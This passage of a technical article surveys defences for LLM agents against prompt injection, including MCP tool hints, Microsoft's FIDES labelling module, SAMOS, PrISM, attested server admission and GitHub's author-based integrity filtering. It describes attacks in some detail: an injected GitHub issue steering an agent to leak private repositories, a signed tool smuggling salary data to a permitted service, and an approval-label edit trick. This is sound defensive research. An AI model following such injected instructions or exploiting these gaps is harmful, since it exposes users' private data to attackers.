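- A policy states when the tool may run. It can be one of the gateway's built-in policies or a new one in Rego.

The servers that Afsar managed to start had a median of eight tools, each needing a schema, a function and a policy. One server in twenty had 46 tools or more. The registry held 24,135 servers in August 2026, so nobody will write these by hand for all of them. A company could reasonably do so for the five or ten servers its staff use most, but it would have to revise them whenever a tool changed.

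Using the four hints is easier. Microsoft suggests always allowing a read-only tool that doesn't reach outside systems. A read-only tool that does reach them could run only with public arguments, and destructive tools might always need the user's approval. But a tool without hints counts as destructive by default. If the gateway applied that default to Afsar's sample, it would ask the user to approve most of the tools.

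### SAMOS, PrISM and mcp-attested

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a Brown University system that reduces the work by labelling tools instead of data. Each tool has a confidentiality level, high or low, for what it reads and another for what it writes. A gateway tracks the session's level and blocks calls that break its policy.

In the GitHub attack, the agent first reads a public issue, which makes the session low. When the agent then follows the injected instructions and tries to read a private repository, SAMOS blocks the read. Microsoft's approach allows the read and blocks the later public post, which leaves room for more legitimate work, such as using private notes to fix a publicly reported bug. SAMOS also needs a way to handle tools that read both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests either splitting such a tool in two or having it return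 a label with each result, which brings back the work that SAMOS was supposed to avoid. The evaluation covers only the GitHub attack.

SAMOS also relies on grouping calls by session. The July specification removed sessions from the protocol, so a gateway like SAMOS now needs another way to group calls. Microsoft's format is less affected because each call carries the label of the agent's context.

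*PrISM* (Anderson, 2026), from Princeton University, puts a proxy between the agent and its servers. It combines strict taint tracking for integrity with PromptArmor, the injection filter described earlier, which checks tool descriptions for malicious instructions. On InjecAgent, PrISM cut the worst-case success rate of indirect injections from 67.75% to 0.13%, but the agent could do less without human help. The filter is the weaker half of the system, given how PromptArmor performed against adaptive attackers.

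The third system, mcp-attested, decides which servers an agent may use at all. In the design that Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes, a server publishes a signed document stating how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before the first tool call, the agent's software checks that:

- the signature is valid and comes from a signer the operator has approved for that level;
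- the server's level is high enough for the task;
- the document applies to this server's address, if it lists any addresses.

The operator also lists the tools the agent may use on each server. For Gmail, the list might include searching and drafting but not deleting. The software then blocks a request to delete everything, even if the server offers a tool for it. Google publishes no signed document for Gmail, so Metere's software relies on a locally signed one.

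In Metere's tests, a language model invented 27,025 tool names to get past the list, and the software refused all of them. An exact comparison of names should do this, so the result mostly confirms that the code works. The signed level applies to the whole server and doesn't label the text it returns.

The systems differ in who vouches for the information and what happens when a server is careless or dishonest:

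| System | Who vouches | A careless server | A lying server |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP hints | The server | May cause needless prompts or remove a necessary one | Can claim to be read-only and then delete files |
| Microsoft's labels | The server, or the gateway's operator | May mark a stranger's text as trusted | Can send false labels, a lax policy or a false list of channel members |
| SAMOS | The tool's developer or an administrator | May mark a tool that reads secrets as low | Falls outside the design, which assumes honest tools |
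| PrISM | The proxy, which tracks the data itself | May pass on an attacker's text, which the proxy should treat as untrusted | Can hide instructions that the filter misses, or leak data sent to it |
| mcp-attested | A signer the operator has approved | May return an attacker's text from a permitted tool | Can misuse any data sent to its permitted tools |

Wrong labels probably come from carelessness more often than from lying. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that a tool's description can stop matching its code when developers neglect the documentation. A label that is never updated could become wrong in the same way.

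### Signed tools that leak data

A signature proves who published a tool, but the publisher may be dishonest or may have included somebody else's malicious code. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a signed tool that reads text from scanned documents but also keeps a copy of a confidential salary sheet. When the agent later uses it to process an invoice, the tool hides the salary data in its request to an outside text-recognition service.

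Labels on individual calls don't reveal this leak because the service is allowed to see invoices and the agent's framework detects only an invoice in the call. Aun and colleagues tested the tool against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which addresses a tool can contact. The defence blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in all three trials, but the salary data reached the permitted service in all three.

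Their solution, germline execution, controls what the tool can see. The system keeps an original copy of the tool that never receives user data. For each call, it makes temporary copies, gives each one only the data that its destination may see, and deletes them afterwards. The copy that contacts the text-recognition service has never held the salary sheet, so it can't leak the sheet. Aun and colleagues detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the alternatives they tested leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes.

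The operator still has to label the data and decide what each destination may see. The method also doesn't cover leaks through timing, or harmful commands sent to a permitted address.

An agent's computer can't copy a tool that runs on somebody else's server. For such tools, Aun and colleagues assume that a reply may contain anything the server was ever allowed to see, and label it accordingly. Confidentiality then no longer depends on trusting the server, but many replies get a stricter label than they need.

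A framework could treat integrity in a similar way by setting a minimum label for each server and joining it with whatever the server sends:

```
label used = server's label ⊔ operator's minimum
```

If the minimum for a stranger's server is (untrusted, public) and the server labels its result (trusted, public), the framework uses (untrusted, public). The server can only make the label stricter than the minimum. The operator would have to set the minimum for a server like GitHub's to (trusted, public) to benefit from its "trusted" labels, and would then depend on GitHub to assign them correctly.

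## What agent frameworks ship and switch on by default

Developers who don't know about prompt injection get only the protection a framework turns on by default. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents inside GitHub's automation service, filters text by its author's standing by default on public repositories. Microsoft's Agent Framework has a much fuller labelling system, but it is experimental and developers have to add it themselves.

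This table covers only protection based on where data came from, as of late 2026 unless it gives another date:

| Component | Release status | Default | Data without a label | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework, security module | Experimental | Off | Public, and either trusted or untrusted (Microsoft's accounts differ) | Tools the developer labels, in Python only (June) |
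| GitHub Copilot CLI | Experimental (June) | Off, behind a feature flag | Not checked | Some tools on GitHub's MCP server |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Generally available since 28 October | On for public repositories, off for private and internal ones | Every item gets a level from its author and history | GitHub content only |
| AgentCore Policy | Generally available since 3 March | Not checked | Has rules about calls instead of labels on data | Calls through its gateway |
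| LangChain and LangGraph | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

"Not checked" leaves the question open. It doesn't mean that a framework lacks the feature.

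### Microsoft's module and its settings

Microsoft declared the core of its framework stable on 2 April 2026, according to the release notes *github microsoft/agent-framework python-1.0.0* (2026). The same package has included a security module since version 1.3.0, but Microsoft has not declared it stable. The module implements FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues.

A developer turns the module on by attaching one configuration object to an agent. According to Microsoft's documentation, the module then does the following unless the developer changes a setting:

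- It stores untrusted tool results in variables.
- It blocks any call that breaks a policy, without asking the user.
- It logs every call it blocks.

These are cautious choices, but the agent needs more set-up before it can do useful work. The module has no quarantined model until the developer supplies one, and until then questions about hidden text return only placeholder answers. Without that model, an agent that summarises email could read a message only by revealing it to the planning model, which makes the context untrusted.

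The module has three levels of confidentiality: public, private, and a top level for passwords and personal details. It has no sets of readers.

Microsoft suggests that developers with an existing agent start with policy checks off. The module still passes labels along, so they can find out which calls it would block before any blocking affects their users. This is probably the most realistic way for a company to adopt the module.

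### Unlabelled tools

In its May post, Microsoft said that the module treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, and asked developers whether untrusted would be a better default. Microsoft's documentation, which was online in June, lists untrusted and public as the default for unlabelled tool results. The documentation is undated, but Microsoft's request for feedback suggests that the stricter default came later.

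The documentation gives another rule for the same case. If a developer declares nothing about a tool's results, they get the combined label of the tool's arguments. This works for a tool that only shortens or translates text. But a tool that fetches a web page may receive a trusted address and return a stranger's text, and the rule would label that text trusted. Developers can avoid the ambiguity by declaring the integrity of every tool that fetches data, which takes one line per tool.

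Even the stricter default covers only integrity. If an unlabelled tool reads a file of passwords, the module marks them as public. A policy that checks only confidentiality would then let the agent publish them.

### Four limitations and later repairs

Microsoft named four limitations when it released the module, including forgotten labels and label creep. A developer can stop label creep only by explicitly dropping the untrusted text from the context. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages, or that fade when the framework summarises an old conversation. Fading labels would be risky, because a summary can preserve an attacker's instruction.

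If a developer switches on approval requests, the user sees which tool the module stopped and which label caused it, but not how the context got that label. The user therefore can't tell whether an "untrusted" label came from a harmless newsletter or a forged invoice.

The remaining limitation is that the quarantined model handles one query and retains nothing from the exchange. It has no tools, so it can't search a long document in several steps. The planning model has to send a new query each time, without access to the text that would help it choose the query. Microsoft considers longer exchanges feasible but left them out of the release.

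Later changes mostly closed gaps in how the module keeps track of labels. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's own notes, lists these among others:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 2 October | Labels apply to tools discovered during a run before the agent can call them |
| 1.21 | 8 October | Developers get a warning when code-execution tools can't support the module's checks |
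| 1.25 | 7 November | An invalid tool policy blocks the call, and hidden values stay hidden until the policy check passes |
| 1.26 | 13 November | Restored messages without a label get a cautious one |

The change in version 1.26 guards against attacks contained in a saved conversation that has lost its labels. The same release added a function for labelling messages from sources other than tools, such as a memory store. Microsoft still called that function experimental.

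The warning in version 1.21 points to a harder problem with agents that write a short program to call several tools and run it in a sandbox. The module checks only calls that pass through its middleware, so it can't enforce its policies on everything such a program does.

In a separate incident on 17 November, somebody uploaded two unauthorised versions of the Python package, both containing code to steal credentials. Microsoft (2026) announced on 25 November that they were no longer on the public package index, but that the framework's code repository would stay offline until it was safe to restore. Labels offer no protection against this attack because the malicious code was part of the framework that enforces them.

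Leaving the module off is consistent with Microsoft's general safety guidance, which makes application developers responsible for validating inputs and securing data flows, while Microsoft supplies the building blocks.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has a narrower version. Microsoft and GitHub added it behind the `FIDES_IFC` setting, which the user has to turn on when starting the program. The agent then keeps one label for its whole context and checks selected calls to GitHub's MCP server. In June 2026, it covered only some of that server's tools and no other servers. GitHub's server also sends labels only if the client requests them.

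### How GitHub filters by author

GitHub Agentic Workflows turns a maintainer's plain-English description of a task, such as sorting new issues or updating documentation, into an automated job. GitHub moved the tool out of public preview on 28 October 2026 and offered it on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

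The agent in such a job reads issues and comments that anyone may have written. GitHub's filter doesn't look for suspicious wording. It gives each item an integrity level, based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it:

| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots; pull requests from within a public repository; everything in private repositories |
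| Unapproved | Content from past contributors and from people GitHub classes as first-time contributors |
| None | Content from people with no history in the repository |
| Blocked | Content from users the maintainer has banned |

The maintainer sets a minimum level. When the agent requests a list of issues, a gateway fetches the list, works out each item's level, and removes items below the minimum before passing the list to the agent. The gateway logs each removal with the author's name and the reason, so a maintainer can check whether the filter removed something useful.

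If the maintainer sets no minimum on a public repository, the software sets it to "approved". On private and internal repositories it applies no filter, according to GitHub's reference documentation from May 2026. This makes little difference for content inside a private repository, since everything there would count as approved anyway. It may matter more if the job can also read public repositories, because text written by strangers there would arrive unfiltered.

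The "approved" setting prevents some of the work that people want these agents to do, such as sorting bug reports from newcomers, which the agent can't see. Lowering the minimum to "unapproved" admits reports from past contributors but not from people contacting the project for the first time. A maintainer who wants every report sorted has to choose "none", which lets in anyone who isn't blocked, including attackers. GitHub recommends "none" for jobs such as spam detection, and advises reviewing their output before applying it.

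Microsoft's triage agent reads the malicious issue but can't publish secrets or change files afterwards. GitHub's default instead withholds the stranger's report from the agent and leaves the agent's available actions unchanged.

### Guards and the reference monitor

The filter is built on decentralised information-flow control, in which each label is a set of tags. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a guard that assigns the tags and a reference monitor that compares them. The guard for GitHub contains all the knowledge about GitHub, such as what a collaborator is and which commits are on the main branch. The reference monitor is a small program that only compares sets, so it would work equally well with tags from another service.

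Let *S* be a set of secrecy tags and *I* a set of integrity tags. An agent may read an item if

```
S(item) ⊆ S(agent)   and   I(item) ⊇ I(agent's minimum)
```

and it may write to a destination if

```
S(agent) ⊆ S(destination)   and   I(agent) ⊇ I(destination)
```

An integrity tag here marks approval, so an item with more tags is more trusted, unlike the author sets described earlier, where a larger set meant less trust. If each level carries its own tag and those of the levels below it, an agent with a minimum of {unapproved, approved} may read a merged commit tagged {unapproved, approved, merged}, but not a newcomer's comment, which has none of these tags.

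In June 2026, the software recorded secrecy tags but didn't enforce the secrecy half of the write rule. GitHub Next acknowledged that the filter couldn't prevent leaks between repositories, and planned to add enforcement. An agent that has read a private repository carries that repository's tag, so enforcement would stop it from posting to a public issue, which lacks the tag.

Such leaks are a practical concern. Levi (2026) reported in *GitLost* that an outsider could make a workflow retrieve data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in its public one.

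Other protections limit the damage when an injection gets past the filter. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, from March 2026, the agent runs in an isolated container with restricted internet access, and separate programs hold its passwords and access tokens. It can read from GitHub but can't write there directly. Instead, it proposes changes, which other software checks after the agent has finished. That software allows only the types of change the maintainer listed, limits their number (to three pull requests, for example), and removes secrets and unwanted links. It can't recognise every secret, since a hijacked agent could encode one.

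Maintainers can also bypass these protections. They don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs that a maintainer adds, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). Each workflow's safety therefore depends on its configuration.

### Overrides

A maintainer can change the level of particular people or items without changing the minimum for everyone. The gateway starts from the level that GitHub's records give and applies the first of these rules that matches:

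1. If the author is on the list of blocked users, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, such as "needs-security-review", its level becomes "none".
3. If the author is on the list of trusted users, the item is at least "approved".
4. If the item has an approval label, such as "human-reviewed", it is at least "approved".

These labels are ordinary GitHub issue tags. Once a maintainer labels a newcomer's bug report "human-reviewed", the agent can read it. If a colleague then adds "needs-security-review", the agent can no longer read the report, because blocking labels override approving ones.

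An optional feature lets maintainers do the same with emoji reactions. A thumbs-up from a sufficiently trusted person raises a comment to "approved", and a thumbs-down lowers it to "none" by default. If a comment has both, the thumbs-down takes precedence. An organisation can also keep its lists of users and labels in one place, so a security team can block an account across all workflows without editing each one.

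An approval label is about the easiest form of endorsement, and it has the usual weakness that a maintainer may miss an instruction in an invisible comment. An attacker might also be able to file a harmless issue, wait for approval and then change it, because GitHub users can normally edit their own issues and the documented rules attach the approval to the issue instead of a fixed version of its text. Anyone who relies on approval labels should test this case.

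Knowing who posted a piece of text doesn't always show where it came from. If a maintainer quotes a stranger's error message in a comment, the quotation gets the maintainer's trust level. GitHub Next notes that everything posted from a stolen maintainer account gets that level too.

### Why GitHub could make filtering a default

GitHub already records who wrote each issue, whether that person belongs to the project, and which commits a maintainer accepted, so it didn't have to ask anyone to label data. One guard covers all the content because it comes from a single service, which GitHub also runs. The trust levels form a single scale with an obvious cutoff.

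Deleting items also does limited damage to many of these jobs. An agent that writes tests or updates documentation needs the accepted code and the maintainers' comments, but not comments from strangers. No user is waiting for an answer, so nobody has to approve exceptions during the run.

A general office agent has few of these advantages. A company's directory can distinguish colleagues from outsiders in a mailbox, which gives the agent a rough equivalent of known authors. But people often want an agent to handle email from outsiders, including customers they have never met, and a filter that admitted only colleagues would hide most of that email. On the open web, most authors have no recorded relationship with the user, so a minimum of "approved" would remove nearly every search result.

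Trust levels are also harder to compare when data comes from several sources. Someone trusted to contribute to a company's software shouldn't gain influence over its payments as a result. An office needs to know who may read each document, which a scale of how much each author is trusted can't represent.

GitHub plans to add guards for services such as the task tracker Jira and the messaging app Slack. Both have registered users with defined roles, so author filtering should carry over fairly well. For email and web search, a framework instead has to let some model read the untrusted text and then restrict what happens next, which is the harder approach that Microsoft took.

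### What became of earlier security defaults

Programmers have been able to use taint tracking before, but most didn't adopt it. Perl turns on taint mode automatically only for programs that run with another user's privileges, and programmers have to request it for all others. Even in taint mode, Perl's standard database interface doesn't check queries for tainted text unless the programmer sets another option.

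Ruby, another programming language, marked outside input as tainted automatically. But it acted on the marks only in programs that raised a safety setting above its default of zero, and few did. Ruby's developers disabled the marks in version 2.7 (2019) and removed the feature in version 3.2 (2022). Netscape also dropped tainting from its browser, although, according to a 1997 JavaScript handbook, it was expected to be on by default in the next major version.

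Parameterised queries did much better, although many programs still lack them. They take about as much effort to write as queries built by joining strings, and they handle names like O'Brien correctly, so programmers have a reason to use them even when they aren't thinking about attackers.

Automatic HTML escaping spread even further. Without escaping, a web page that displays a visitor's comment could run any code in that comment. Escaping replaces characters such as "<" with codes that make the browser display them as text. Two widely used tools for building websites made this automatic, Django in 2008 and Ruby on Rails in 2010. This broke some existing pages, and developers had to mark their own HTML as safe.

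That mark is a label, and Rails keeps track of it when a program joins strings together. So tracking the origin of data can become a default. The difference from taint mode is that a failed check in Perl stops the program with an error, while Rails converts the text and carries on, and the visitor's comment displays correctly.

Agent frameworks have no equivalent conversion for natural language. Storing an email in a variable comes closest, since the run continues and the text can still reach the user intact. But the planning model can no longer read the email, which some tasks require. Blocking a call or asking for approval is much more like Perl's error message.

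### What adoption costs

The amount of labelling work depends on who does it. In Microsoft's triage example, a developer adds a security declaration to each of four tools and lists the issue-reading tool as allowed in an untrusted context, which takes a few minutes for someone who understands the tools. Microsoft's gateway for other companies' servers needs three items for every tool, so a company with ten servers of eight tools each would need 240 items, though it could reuse some built-in policies. A maintainer on GitHub doesn't have to write any labels, because GitHub wrote the guard.

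Lost tasks are a bigger obstacle. FIDES lowered completion by about 23 points even with the stronger model that Costa and colleagues tested. Better models can't recover the tasks where untrusted text has to determine the action. GitHub doesn't give a comparable figure for its filter in the documents above. Its logs would be a good source, since they include a count of what the filter deletes.

Hiding text also takes extra model calls. In the meeting-request example, the basic agent calls the planning model three times, including once for the final answer, while FIDES calls it six times and the quarantined model twice. Microsoft notes that hiding text can save money on the planning model, which no longer has to process what may be a long text. It recommends a cheaper model for the quarantined questions. Microsoft also says the checks add a delay to each call but gives no measurements. Comparing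 two labels takes almost no time, so nearly all of the delay probably comes from the additional model calls.

Approval prompts are the only burden that labels can reduce, as tests by Kolluri and colleagues showed, but only for agents that already ask for approval before every consequential call. If an agent currently never asks for approval, every prompt is a new interruption. GitHub's workflows run unattended without prompts, but maintainers who want outsiders' reports included have to review and label them.

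Of these drawbacks, failed tasks seem the most likely to keep labels off by default. Tool makers can do the labelling once for all their users, and model calls keep getting cheaper. Users notice a failed task immediately but usually don't notice a prevented attack, so a framework maker that switched on strict checks would mostly hear complaints.

### Pressure from standards and regulators

Outside pressure could change that calculation, but it is still general. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre only gives advice, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) still has no standard labels. OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications but doesn't require anyone to track provenance.

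The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further, requiring systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically and to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. It doesn't require labels on the data an agent reads, and most office agents would probably fall outside the high-risk class. The logging duty may still encourage companies to use such labels. Microsoft's module records the calls it blocks, and Microsoft recommends the module to companies that need an audit trail for compliance.
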